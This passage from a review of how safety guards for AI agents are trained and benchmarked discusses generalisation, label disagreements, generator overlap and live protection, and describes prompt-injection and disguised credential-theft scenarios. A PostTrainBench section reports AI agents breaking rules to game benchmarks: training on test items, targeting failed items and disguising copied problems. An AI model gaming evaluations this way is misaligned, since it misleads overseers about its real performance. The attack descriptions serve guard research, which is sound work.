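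Excluding R-Judge and ASSEBench increases TACIT's average drop from 20.5 to 27.5 points. This correction is crude, because the other four benchmarks may simply be harder.

Some runs may occur in two benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson split each benchmark into training and test parts, they kept all copies of a run in the same part. They do not mention doing this for the leave-one-out test, so copies of test runs could have stayed in the training data. Similarly, 10.5% of Fomin's prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Because leaving out one dataset does not remove copies in another, developers need a similarity search as well as a hold-out.

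Closely related benchmarks should be left out of training together. Fomin tested this by removing all the datasets in one category of attack at once. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain open requests for harmful content. The detector caught 71.1% of their prompts when one was left out at a time, and 44.6% when both were. For the three datasets of planted instructions, the rate barely changed, from 62.3% when one was left out at a time to 61.6% when all three were. A developer can decide which benchmarks belong together by checking who made them and by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier often confuses two benchmarks, they should be left out together.

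A guard may still score poorly on a benchmark that shares an origin with its training data. AgentDoG's training data and ATBench came from the same kind of pipeline, and *AgentDoG* and Li and colleagues both judge a run by what the agent does. Yet in Jiao and Anderson's tests, AgentDoG did far better on R-Judge than on ATBench. Some benchmarks are harder than others, so a low score need not mean that the guard failed to generalise.

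### When two benchmarks disagree about "unsafe"

A guard can also lose points because the new benchmark uses a different labelling rule. Suppose a guard applies the rule it learned correctly to 90% of the runs in a new benchmark, but the new benchmark's rule gives the opposite label for 25% of the runs. If the guard's errors are unrelated to the disagreements, its measured accuracy is

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70.

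The score is 20 points lower although the guard is as good as ever at what it learned to do.

TraceSafe probably contains many such cases. In one pair of runs, a user gives the agent a Twitter username and password, and the agent passes them to a login tool. The messages and actions are identical in both runs. In the safe version, the tool's description names its two inputs "username" and "password". In the unsafe version, it names them "u" and "p" without explanation, so it is unclear which input is for the password. Training on the other five benchmarks gives a guard little basis for labeling this unsafe, and many people would also call it safe. Of TraceSafe's 1,080 unsafe runs, 630 involve some mismatch between an action and the tool's interface, though not all are as subtle as this one.

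Training on TraceSafe raised TACIT's score on that benchmark from 48.3 to 86.5. Much of this improvement may come from learning what TraceSafe's developers count as unsafe. If so, the fall in the leave-one-out test is weaker evidence about the guard's ability to recognise danger than it seems. Jiao and Anderson point out that each of the six benchmarks has its own safety policy, and recommend building a dataset with consistent labels.

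Adjusting the threshold helps distinguish some of these causes. If the guard ranks runs well but the new benchmark is stricter, a lower threshold should recover most of the loss. Jiao and Anderson chose a new threshold for released guards on each benchmark's training part. Average macro-F1 rose from 38.4 to 54.4 for Qwen3Guard and from 52.2 to 60.9 for Llama Guard 3, but only from 62.3 to 65.5 for AgentDoG. A badly placed threshold therefore explains a large part of Qwen3Guard's problem but only a small part of AgentDoG's. Jiao and Anderson do not report the same adjustment for TACIT on left-out benchmarks, where it would be most informative.

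Changing the threshold does not help when the benchmark and the training data disagree about which kinds of run are unsafe. To detect such a disagreement, developers have to relabel a sample of the left-out benchmark by the rule used in training and score the guard against both sets of labels. If the guard in the example above scored 70% on the benchmark's labels and 90% on the new ones, its developers would know that it had learned a different rule rather than lost its skill. Labelling 100 runs by hand, as Zheng and colleagues did for Nemotron-AIQ, would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

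## The view that training should match the setting of use

A held-out benchmark measures how well a guard handles unfamiliar data, but the people who deploy a guard often know what kind of data it will process. A company that runs one agent program with a fixed set of tools needs a guard that works on that program's runs, and a poor score on R-Judge may not matter to it. For such a company, similarity between the training data and the setting of use is an advantage. Developers who take this view try to match the training data to the setting's tools, record format, likely attacks and unit of judgement (single actions or whole runs).

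The drawback of matching training to the setting of use is that a good score supports claims only about that setting. Those claims may stop being true when the company changes its agent or its tools.

### Why chat guards miss unsafe runs

Guards built to moderate chat often fail to flag unsafe agent runs. *AgentDoG* reports results for several of these guards on the 500-run release of ATBench, half of which is unsafe. Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3Guard caught 10.8%, both with no false alarms.

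*AgentDoG* suggests that these guards fail because they were trained on single prompts and short dialogues, where the wording reveals the harm. They usually judge whether the last message of a conversation is safe, and in the mail run that message is harmless.

This view is a hypothesis, but one comparison supports it. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model, on agent runs raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 91.8% on R-Judge and from 60.9% to 80.4% on the safety part of ASSEBench. Neither benchmark came from AgentDoG's pipeline.

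The lack of agent runs in the training data probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Llama Guard 3 and AgentDoG, since Llama Guard 3 closed more than half of it when Jiao and Anderson gave both guards a new threshold for each benchmark. Chat guards also don't all err in the same direction. PolyGuard caught 87.6% of the unsafe ATBench runs but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

### Training on runs from one agent program

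Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, trained guards on runs of OpenClaw, an agent program that works with files, a command line and a browser. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A search agent looks for research on attacks against agents and sorts what it finds. It collected 110 papers published up to 1 January 2026 and condensed them into 28 categories of risk and 32 methods of attack.
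2. A task generator turns these into 7,308 tasks in English and Chinese, nearly all with three or four steps. Each category of risk gets between 243 and 276 tasks.
3. OpenClaw carries out the tasks, and the pipeline records its messages, tool calls, command outputs and file changes.
4. An annotation module labels each finished run safe or unsafe and cites the evidence.
5. The guard trains on the labelled runs. Its errors on a held-back part of the same data determine which tasks the next round adds.

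In one task, the user wants to steal a project's stored passwords and a private key. He first asks for a list of the relevant files, which he calls a security audit. He then asks for a script to read them, for an encoding that will protect the characters in transfer, and finally for an upload to a "compliance" server. Each request sounds routine on its own, so the guard has to evaluate them together.

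The agent's actions in these runs are real, whereas StepGen has one language model write the actions and most of the tool results. Training on real runs should better prepare the guard for the mistakes that OpenClaw actually makes. But every task in the pool has a malicious aim, so the guard sees no ordinary work that it should approve. The safe runs are those where OpenClaw refused, failed or stopped, so the guard could partly learn to separate finished tasks from unfinished ones.

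#### Results on OpenClaw runs

The headline result of *BraveGuard* is a rise in accuracy from 38.8% to 82.4% on the hardest part of AgentHazard. The lower figure is an average over seven existing guards. Five of these are built to moderate chat and average about 28%, while the other two are versions of AgentDoG and score 64% and 65%. The gain over AgentDoG, which was already trained on agent runs, is about 18 points.

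The table shows results for tasks that OpenClaw carried out with GPT-5.5 as its language model. The published rates are consistent with 263 runs, 195 of them unsafe, and the false-alarm rates follow from these counts.

| Guard | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1% | 1% | 26.2% | 2.0 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 22% | 65.0% | 72.0 |
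| GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge | 85% | 57% | 74.1% | 83.0 |
| BraveGuard, from Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 38% | 83.7% | 89.2 |
| A guard that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 74.1% | 85.2 |

BraveGuard caught far more unsafe runs than AgentDoG but also raised more false alarms. If we give safe and unsafe runs equal weight, BraveGuard's accuracy is about 77%, compared with 69% for AgentDoG, a real improvement but much smaller than 18 points. When OpenClaw used Gemini 3.1 Pro, 244 of the 263 runs were unsafe. Flagging every run as unsafe would have been right 92.8% of the time, while the three BraveGuard models averaged 89.7%.

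The test and the training data share authors as well as an agent program. Seven of AgentHazard's nine authors also worked on BraveGuard. Feng and colleagues state that they used no benchmark item for training or for choosing between models, and their literature search ended before AgentHazard came out in April 2026. But they report no similarity search, and people who built a benchmark may write similar tasks without copying any.

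An ablation does not establish how much the new tasks add beyond the benefit of training on agent runs, because the results in its middle rows cannot come from the same test. For a guard trained on a fixed list of risks, the published catch rate and F1 imply 71 false alarms, but the test has only 68 safe runs.

#### Results away from OpenClaw

BraveGuard has a published F1 of 86.1 on the 500-run ATBench, compared with 88.8 and 88.4 for two versions of AgentDoG. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to format, because AgentDoG was trained on records laid out like ATBench's and BraveGuard was not. The gap may be only about a point, since BraveGuard's accuracy and catch rate imply an F1 of 87.5. But the comparison leaves out the version of AgentDoG built on Qwen3-4B, which scored 93.0 in its developers' own test.

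BraveGuard did much worse on R-Judge, with an accuracy of 57.8%, while the three versions of AgentDoG scored between 78.2% and 91.8%. BraveGuard caught 91.2% of the unsafe runs but must have wrongly flagged about 80% of the safe ones. On ATBench, it wrongly flagged only about 22% of safe runs. Both formats were new to BraveGuard, so format alone doesn't explain the difference in false-alarm rates well. The lack of ordinary tasks in its training data may matter more.

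A result from *HazardAuditor* is also hard to reconcile with the format explanation. Its guard led BraveGuard by much more on OpenClaw runs than on Codex runs, although BraveGuard had trained on OpenClaw. The most direct test would be to rewrite ATBench's runs in OpenClaw's format, change nothing else, and score BraveGuard again. If its F1 stayed the same, its developers would have to look for the cause in the tasks or the labels.

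Feng and colleagues also suggest using BraveGuard to monitor a run in progress, but its training does not match that use either, because it was trained only on complete runs. To interrupt the upload in the example above, a guard would have to judge the run from three harmless-looking steps, before there is any outcome.

### Rebuilding a benchmark for two products

Developers can match the test, as well as the training data, to the setting of use. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted ATBench to OpenClaw and to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They kept the method of generating runs, the safe-or-unsafe verdict and the classification by risk source, failure mode and harm. Within that classification, they added or reinterpreted categories for each product.

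| | ATBench-Claw | ATBench-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent works with | tools, add-on skills, sessions, outside services | code repositories, a command line, patches, software packages |
| New dangers | doubt about who sent an instruction, contaminated session history, skipped approvals, messages to the wrong channel | instructions hidden in repository files, compromised packages, destructive changes to a project, unsafe scripts |
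| Reinterpreted dangers | few | many, such as false tool results in the form of misleading build or test output |
| Record | a session transcript with the available tools and skills | the conversation, a tool catalogue and a log of runtime events |

The new categories matter because a generic guard may not check for these dangers. In an OpenClaw session that combines several message channels, an instruction may come from someone who isn't authorized to give it, and it can differ from a legitimate request only in who sent it.

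Chat guards caught a smaller share of unsafe runs in ATBench-Codex than in ATBench-Claw. Llama Guard 3 fell from 40% in ATBench-Claw to 10% in ATBench-Codex, and the larger Qwen3Guard fell from 23% to 7%. Judging by the published scores, about 59% of runs in ATBench-Claw and 50% in ATBench-Codex are unsafe, but this difference cannot affect the catch rates, which count only unsafe runs. The guards used their own instructions, while the general models in the comparison received AgentDoG's, so some of the guards' weakness may come from the wording of the task.

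A version of AgentDoG caught 93% and 92% of the unsafe runs in the two benchmarks, with false alarms on about 21% and 28% of the safe ones. The guard was trained on generic runs, and Yang and colleagues describe no retraining for either product. This is some evidence against the need to match the setting, but familiarity with the generator may explain some of the guard's success, because its training data came from the same kind of pipeline as both benchmarks. Scoring BraveGuard on ATBench-Claw would help separate the effects of product and generator, because BraveGuard's training data and the benchmark cover the same product but come from different generators. If AgentDoG did better there and BraveGuard did better on AgentHazard's OpenClaw runs, the generator would seem to matter more than the product.

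### Training once for several interfaces

Matching training to every setting separately would require a new guard for each one. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training one guard on the same cases in several forms. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets as conversations, records of a single agent and records of several agents working together. With the original prompts and answers, this gave 8,482 examples.

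A plan to leak customer data, for instance, might be an open request in one version and a tool call deep inside an agent's run in another. The guard should reach the same verdict on both. Pham and colleagues encourage this with a contrastive loss, which pulls versions of one case together in the guard's internal representation and pushes other cases away. For version i it is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ],

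where z is a version's embedding, scaled to length 1, p runs over P(i), the other versions of the same case with the same label, and a runs over everything i is compared with. The constant τ is 0.07. Suppose a version has a similarity of 0.6 to its one partner and 0.5 to one unrelated example. The fraction is about 0.81 and the loss about 0.21. If the two similarities were swapped, the loss would be about 1.64, and training would correct it much more strongly.

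A second term discourages misplaced confidence. Let cᵢ be the guard's confidence in its verdict on version i, and rᵢ the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions of that case. The penalty is

0.2 · max(0, cᵢ − rᵢ − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, rᵢ − cᵢ − 0.05)².

A guard that is 95% confident about a prompt, but averages only 60% confidence in the correct label on the other versions, gets a penalty of 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. The penalty for the opposite mismatch is half as large. An operator who sends doubtful cases to a human needs confidence figures that remain reliable on unfamiliar records. This part of the training appears to work, since the average gap between the guard's confidence and its accuracy on ATBench fell from 49 points to 8.

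#### How UniGuard compares with specialists

The base model is the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives F1 on ATBench and on two benchmarks in which the guard must apply a policy supplied with each case.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
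| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

The guards specialized for agent runs and for policy violations each score highest on the benchmark closest to their purpose, but PolicyGuard fails almost completely on ATBench. UniGuard performs more evenly across benchmarks and kept its original ability to judge prompts and answers, where its F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average. This looks like a reasonable tradeoff for an operator who can run only one guard.

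UniGuard's F1 on ATBench, however, is no evidence that it can tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Its score of 66.4 is exactly what a guard that flags every run would get on the 1,000-run release, which, judging by AgentDoG's score, was the version used. UniGuard may not have flagged everything, since many other combinations of catches and false alarms give the same F1. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate would show whether it can separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

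ATBench is also less new to UniGuard than the label "unseen" suggests. UniGuard's agent records cover 14 kinds of failure, which match the 14 failure modes in *AgentDoG* and ATBench one for one and in the same order, though the names differ. Pham and colleagues claim only that their guard transfers to new interfaces, not that it can handle new domains, tools or policies.

Two ablations support matching. Leaving out the agent records lowered F1 on ATBench by about four points, while leaving out the user prompts made almost no difference. However, agent records make up nearly half of the examples, so leaving them out also removed far more data. In the other ablation, Pham and colleagues added examples derived from PolicyGuardBench's own training portion. F1 rose by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench and by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. The guard seems more likely to have learned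 PolicyGuardBench's particular policies than to have learned to apply written policies in general, because F1 hardly changed on DynaBench, which also tests written policies.

### Matching a setting or matching a test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) shows how far a developer can go in matching training to a test. The developers were AI agents. Each received a base model without post-training, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score. They could use any method and almost any data, but not the benchmark's test items. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, tool calls, writing and health advice, so the results concern ability rather than safety.

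Training a model for one benchmark can greatly improve its score on that benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a small Google model to 89% on BFCL, a test of tool calls, compared with 67% for the version Google trained for general use. But across all seven benchmarks, the best agent's models averaged only 23.2%, less than half the official models' average. Rank and colleagues point out that base models often fail simply because they answer in the wrong format. Teaching the format can therefore raise scores a lot, and the same may be true for guards.

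The agents generally knew that they were not allowed to train on test items, yet an audit by a language model produced 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test and trained on it. Others were subtler:

- Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL items its model had failed, by number, and generated training examples for those failures.
- Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of HealthBench, a test of health advice, to find the mix of themes and the marking criteria, and wrote training data to fit.
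- Opus 4.6 also copied coding problems and added a suffix to the function names, which left the logic and the test cases unchanged.

A search for copied text might catch the last case but could easily miss the first two, because the new examples need not resemble any test item. The audit also has limits. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's evaluation data, apparently because the dataset's "train" portion contains it. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, so the run behind the 89% presumably passed the audit, but the agent's record on this benchmark is a reason to treat that result with caution.

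Opus 4.6's method on BFCL is much the same as BraveGuard's fifth step. In both cases, the developer studies a model's failures and writes data to correct them. Feng and colleagues took the failures from their own generated runs, while Opus 4.6 took them from the test. We can distinguish matching a setting from matching a test by asking whether the developer would have produced the same data if the test had contained different items from the same setting. Feng and colleagues probably would have, but Opus 4.6 clearly would not, because it would have studied different failures.

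Developers training a guard for a company's mail assistant may copy the company's mail tool, its record format and the sort of attack its staff receive. If they then notice that the guard missed the mail run in a benchmark and write 50 more training attacks on folders of contracts in response, the benchmark no longer measures how well the guard protects the mailbox. Reading a benchmark's published list of risks is one of the unclear cases, because the list reveals no test items but shows which dangers the test includes and leaves out. A sensible precaution is to have somebody else collect a second test from the same setting after training ends.

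### Training the agent itself

A developer can also train the agent itself to behave safely, with or without a guard. *AgentAlign* (2025) trains agents on data that teaches them to refuse harmful tasks. It tests this method on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Ministral, Qwen and Functionary families, and compares it with simpler measures such as an instruction to refuse. The tests use 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm, as well as benign requests.

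The evaluation reports the average score over all tasks and the average over tasks the agent did not refuse. Both are needed because an agent can score low on harmful tasks either by refusing them or by being incompetent. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks, scoring zero on them, and averages 0.5 on the other 20. Its overall average is 0.10. If its average on the tasks it attempted was also 0.5 before training, the agent has learned to refuse and has probably kept its skill.

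AgentAlign's training data matches the setting of the AgentHarm benchmark, since in both the user is the one who wants harm. The match may be closer still, because Mou and colleagues found that the tool descriptions in these two were more similar than in any other pair they compared. A good result on AgentHarm would therefore be little evidence of how an agent performs on AgentDojo, where the user's request is legitimate and an agent that refuses it has failed.

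*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, rejects this kind of training entirely. It argues that refusal suits chat because the harm there is in the text, whereas an agent does harm when its action exceeds the authority the user granted, which does not appear in the text the model reads. It makes three empirical claims: models trained to resist attacks learn surface patterns instead of intent, the training makes agents worse at multi-step tasks before any threat appears, and even leading models without such training overstep their authority in ordinary use. It concludes that developers should limit an agent's permissions outside the model and judge safety relative to each deployment.

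The claim about missing authority is too general. In the mail run, the user's request for a summary is enough to show that sending contracts to a stranger was not authorised. But the argument applies to many less obvious cases. One company may let its assistant send contracts to outside lawyers without asking, while another requires approval every time. The same run is then safe at the first company and unsafe at the second, and a guard trained only on the text of such runs cannot judge it correctly for both.

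The setting therefore matters more than similar tools and formats would suggest. A guard trained on the first company's runs would apply that company's permissions at the second, even though a similarity check would find that the two companies' runs match very closely. Developers can avoid this by including the permissions in the guard's input and training it on pairs of identical runs whose labels differ only because the permissions do.

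## What the evidence says on the disputed points

Supporters of the five practices disagree most about whether similarity to the training data explains high scores, whether a test is independent if it shares a generator with the training data, and whether a guard that scores well will protect an agent in real use. Guard developers have run experiments on all three questions, though most are small.

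### Does similarity explain high scores?

StepGuard's training data resembled the benchmarks mainly in tool descriptions, and Zheng and colleagues retrained the guard to test whether this had raised its scores. They removed every first-stage example containing a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to any benchmark tool's description, leaving 2,814 of the 3,000 examples. They then trained one guard on the full set and one on the reduced set, using the same starting model and settings and skipping the second stage of training.

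The guard trained on less data did slightly better than the other, with an average accuracy of 80.9% compared with 79.2% and an average F1 of 81.1 compared with 80.9. Zheng and colleagues conclude that overlap in tool descriptions is unlikely to be the main reason for StepGuard's performance.

However, the change is larger than the averages show. The table below gives catch rates and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 and each benchmark's split of safe and unsafe cases. Each cell gives the figure for the full training set first, then the figure for the filtered set.

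| Benchmark | Accuracy | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 64.1% / 67.2% | 84% / 71% | 55% / 37% |
| R-Judge | 87.4% / 90.6% | 92% / 86% | 18% / 4% |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 91.3% / 94.3% | 99% / 100% | 12% / 8% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8% / 71.4% | 93% / 83% | 46% / 41% |

The filtered guard caught fewer unsafe cases on three of the four benchmarks and raised fewer false alarms on all four. It may have missed more cases because it no longer had familiar tools to help it recognise danger, as overlap would suggest, but a simpler explanation for both changes is that it was less likely to flag cases in general. Zheng and colleagues also trained only one guard on each set, and two guards trained on the same data might differ as much.

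The result is compatible with a modest benefit from overlap. Accuracy changed by +3.0, −2.4, +3.1 and +3.2 points on the four benchmarks. If these are independent measurements of one effect, the 95% interval for the average change is −2.7 to +6.1 points. That assumption is generous because all four come from the same pair of guards.

The filter also removed only 6% of the examples and probably not much of the similarity. For 80% of ATBench runs, the closest tool description had a similarity below 0.90 even before filtering. A run that lost a match at 0.92 may well have kept another at 0.89. Zheng and colleagues do not report the similarity after filtering, so readers cannot tell how different the two training sets were.

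They also left the security part of ASSEBench out of this test. None of its tool descriptions come within 0.90 of the training data, so there were no near matches to remove, and a change in its score would have given some idea of how much scores vary for other reasons.

The TS-Bench figures allow a rough check of whether gains rise with similarity, though Mou and colleagues do not make this comparison. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the second is for TS-Guard. The MMS is the higher of the usable values for the two parts of the training data.

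| Test data | Instruction MMS | F1 | Gain | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 0.807 | 63.0 / 94.8 | 31.8 | 84% / 94% | 78% / 4% |
| AgentHarm | 0.787 | 80.2 / 90.2 | 10.0 | 90% / 97% | 88% / 46% |
| AgentDojo | 0.776 | 50.5 / 86.2 | 35.7 | 99% / 89% | 78% / 7% |

TS-Guard gained most on AgentDojo, whose instructions are the least similar to its training data. But three benchmarks are weak evidence of a relationship between similarity and gain, especially when their similarities differ by only 0.03. The ranking also depends on which text the evaluator compares. When tool descriptions are compared instead, AgentHarm is the most similar to the training data and Agent Security Bench the least.

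The ranking of the benchmarks also depends on how improvement is measured. The starting model already had an F1 of 80 on AgentHarm, so it could gain at most 20 points there. Training closed 86% of the gap to a perfect score on Agent Security Bench, 72% on AgentDojo and 50% on AgentHarm. By this measure, Agent Security Bench, which supplied some of the training data, moves into first place.

The last two columns suggest a different explanation for the gains. The starting model flagged most steps, safe or not, and TS-Guard mainly learned not to flag safe ones. On AgentDojo, it caught fewer unsafe steps than the starting model did. A guard could probably learn to flag fewer safe steps from many different mixtures of safe and unsafe runs, so the gains are weak evidence for or against an effect of overlap.

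A better experiment would compare two groups of guards. One group loses the near matches, and the other loses the same number of random examples with the same labels and risk sources. The evaluator scores both groups separately on "near" test items, which had a close match before the filtering, and on "far" items, which did not:

overlap effect = (R_near − F_near) − (R_far − F_far),

where R is the average accuracy of the guards that lost random examples and F that of the guards that lost the near matches. Suppose the first group scores 85% on near items and 80% on far ones, and the second scores 81% and 79%. The effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points. Subtracting the far items removes any general difference in quality between the two training sets.

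The four changes in accuracy above suggest that a single guard's score has a standard deviation of about two points. If so, detecting a two-point difference between the groups on one benchmark would take about 16 guards in each group, and the subtraction above would take more. At StepGuard's eight GPU-hours per guard, two groups of 16 would take about 256 GPU-hours.

Even this experiment would miss the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found with murder mysteries, where accuracy rose on stories that had no duplicate in the training data. Detecting such a gain requires comparing the training data as a whole with the test as a whole.

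### Is a test independent if it shares a generator with the training data?

*AgentDoG* calls the 500-run release of ATBench a held-out test of its guard. The test has no tools in common with the guard's training data, but both use the same pipeline and classification of risks.

If the pipeline leaves traces that a guard can learn, training should raise accuracy more on ATBench than on other benchmarks. It did for all three base models used to build versions of AgentDoG. The table shows accuracy before and after training, with the gain in brackets.

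| Starting model | ATBench, 500 runs | R-Judge | ASSEBench, safety part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.6 / 92.8 (+31.2) | 68.4 / 91.8 (+23.4) | 60.9 / 80.4 (+19.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.4 / 87.4 (+28.0) | 68.4 / 91.7 (+23.3) | 58.8 / 79.8 (+21.0) |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 / 87.6 (+38.0) | 53.7 / 78.2 (+24.5) | 55.2 / 81.1 (+25.9) |

The average gain was about 32 points on ATBench and 23 on the other two benchmarks. Familiarity with the pipeline may account for the extra nine points, but ATBench could also be easier to learn, for example because its labels are more consistent. Most of the gain also appeared on benchmarks from other sources, so the guard learned much more than patterns specific to one generator.

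GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on this release of ATBench, less than three points behind the best AgentDoG. That small gap is weak evidence that the pipeline gave AgentDoG little advantage, because GPT-5.2 also had an advantage as one of the four models whose votes determined the labels. All four agreed on 273 of the 500 runs, and people checked only a fifth of those. Gemini-3-Flash, which took no part in the labelling, was 3.4 points ahead of the best AgentDoG on R-Judge but 17.2 points behind it on ATBench.

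#### Why one guard has two very different ATBench scores

*AgentDoG* reports 92.8% accuracy on ATBench for its guard built on Qwen3-4B, while Zheng and colleagues report 61.9% for the same guard. The figures are compatible because Zheng and colleagues used the later release of ATBench, which has 1,000 runs. Li and colleagues, who built that release, report a similar 64.0%.

The drop could mean that AgentDoG had relied on something specific to the first release. The table compares AgentDoG with three general models. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

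| Model | Accuracy, 500 runs | Accuracy, 1,000 runs | Safe runs wrongly flagged, 500 runs | Safe runs wrongly flagged, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, from Qwen3-4B | 92.8% | 64.0% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | 59.2% | under 1% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 18% | 41% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.6% | 76.4% | 1% | 18% |

AgentDoG lost the most accuracy, mainly because it flagged many more safe runs as unsafe. The larger release pairs safe and unsafe variants of the same scenario, but AgentDoG's training data does not. AgentDoG could have learned to rely on small differences between safe and unsafe scenarios, which would not help it tell paired variants apart.

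This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B's false-alarm rate rose almost as much without any guard training. The new safe runs are evidently harder for most models.

The larger release used the same risk classification as AgentDoG's training data, and many of its tools came from ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, the two public collections that supplied most of AgentDoG's training tools. AgentDoG still did badly on it, so shared risk categories and tool sources are not enough for a high score.

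The shared classification seems to matter more when a guard has to name the type of risk. On the first release, a version of AgentDoG trained for this task named the right risk source in 82.0% of unsafe runs, while the best general model did so in 41.6%. The general models had the categories in their instructions but had not been trained to apply them. A guard trained on one classification will therefore have an advantage on any benchmark that uses the same categories, even if its training data and the benchmark share no runs or tools.

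#### What ATBench's transfer experiment tests

Li and colleagues tested whether what models learn from their synthetic runs applies elsewhere. They generated 2,000 new runs with the engine behind ATBench, trained Qwen3.5-4B on them, and evaluated it on R-Judge. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6% and F1 from 82.0 to 87.3. They conclude that the engine captures patterns found in real agent runs, not just artefacts of generation.

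A gain of 6.6 points on 564 runs is too large to be explained by chance in which runs R-Judge contains. But nearly all of it came from fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged about 20% of R-Judge's safe runs before training and 5% after, but caught about 81 or 82% of the unsafe runs both times. Training on the synthetic runs therefore made the model better at recognising safe behaviour but not at detecting unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on 2,000 runs from another source, which might have had the same effect.

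The model improved much more at naming risks on ATBench itself. Its accuracy rose from 6.6% to 32.2% on the source of the risk, from 3.0% to 12.3% on the failure mode and from 8.2% to 31.5% on the harm. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, scored 33.6%, 13.5% and 30.2%. The 2,000 examples from the engine seem to have been enough to make up for a very large difference in general ability, as one would expect if much of the task is learning how ATBench applies its categories.

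Li and colleagues do not report how well the trained model separates safe from unsafe runs on ATBench, the result that would bear most directly on independence. The model scored 45.9% before training. A rise to 85% would be a gain of 39 points on the engine's own benchmark, compared with 7 on R-Judge. Even allowing for the extra room for improvement on ATBench, that would suggest that much of what the model learned was specific to the engine. A rise to only 55% would suggest that little of it was. The experiment is evidence that the engine's runs are useful for training, but not that ATBench is a fair test of guards trained on them.

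StepGuard is a milder case. Its classification of risks follows ATBench's, and five of its eight authors also worked on ATBench. Yet its accuracy is 71.2% on ATBench, compared with 82% on the unrelated NVIDIA runs. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but there is no obvious sign that these links gave StepGuard an advantage on ATBench.

#### Separating the generator from the categories

Leaving a benchmark out of training cannot isolate the effect of a shared generator, because the new benchmark usually differs in its categories and labelling rule as well. A crossed experiment could. Developers would train one guard on runs from generator A and another on runs from generator B, then test both on fresh runs from each:

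home advantage = ½ [(S_AA + S_BB) − (S_AB + S_BA)],

where S_AB is the score of the guard trained on A and tested on B. Suppose the guards score 88% and 84% on their own generators and 74% and 78% on each other's. The home advantage is ½ (172 − 152) = 10 points. A harder test lowers one score in each pair of brackets, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and so do differences in the quality of the training data.

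The developers would first do this with two generators that share a classification of risks, such as StepGen and ATBench's engine, so the resulting advantage would come from the generators alone. They would then repeat it with each generator using its own classification. Any increase in the advantage would measure what a shared classification adds.

### Does a good score mean protection at work?

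Zheng and colleagues tested this by putting StepGuard between an agent and its tools. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. They used AgentDojo, AgentHarm and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of prompt injection in changing environments. They measured harm on AgentDojo and AgentDyn by the share of attacks that succeeded, and on AgentHarm by a score for how far the agent carried out harmful requests.

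| Benchmark | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Benign tasks completed, no guard | Benign tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

StepGuard's overall result, a 77.3% reduction in successful attacks, combines a 95% reduction on AgentDojo with a 56% reduction on AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, nearly all attacks failed with the guard in place, and the agent completed about one more benign task out of 97 than it did without the guard.

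On AgentHarm, StepGuard prevented most of the harm, but the agent lost a quarter of the benign tasks it had completed without the guard. Whether an operator would accept this depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of requests, and we treat the malicious score as the rate of completed harmful tasks, StepGuard would prevent about 19 harmful tasks and block about 1,800 benign ones in 10,000 requests. The guard would be worthwhile only if the operator considered each harmful task more than 90 times as bad as a lost benign one.

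#### Which scores predict the live results

The live results can be compared with scores on recorded steps from the same environments. In the table, Qwen3-4B is StepGuard's starting model, used as a guard without further training. The catch and false-alarm rates are again calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Guard | F1 on TS-Bench-Dojo | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | F1 on TS-Bench-Harm | Caught / wrongly flagged on TS-Bench-Harm | Malicious score / benign tasks completed on AgentHarm |
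|---|---|---|---|---|---|
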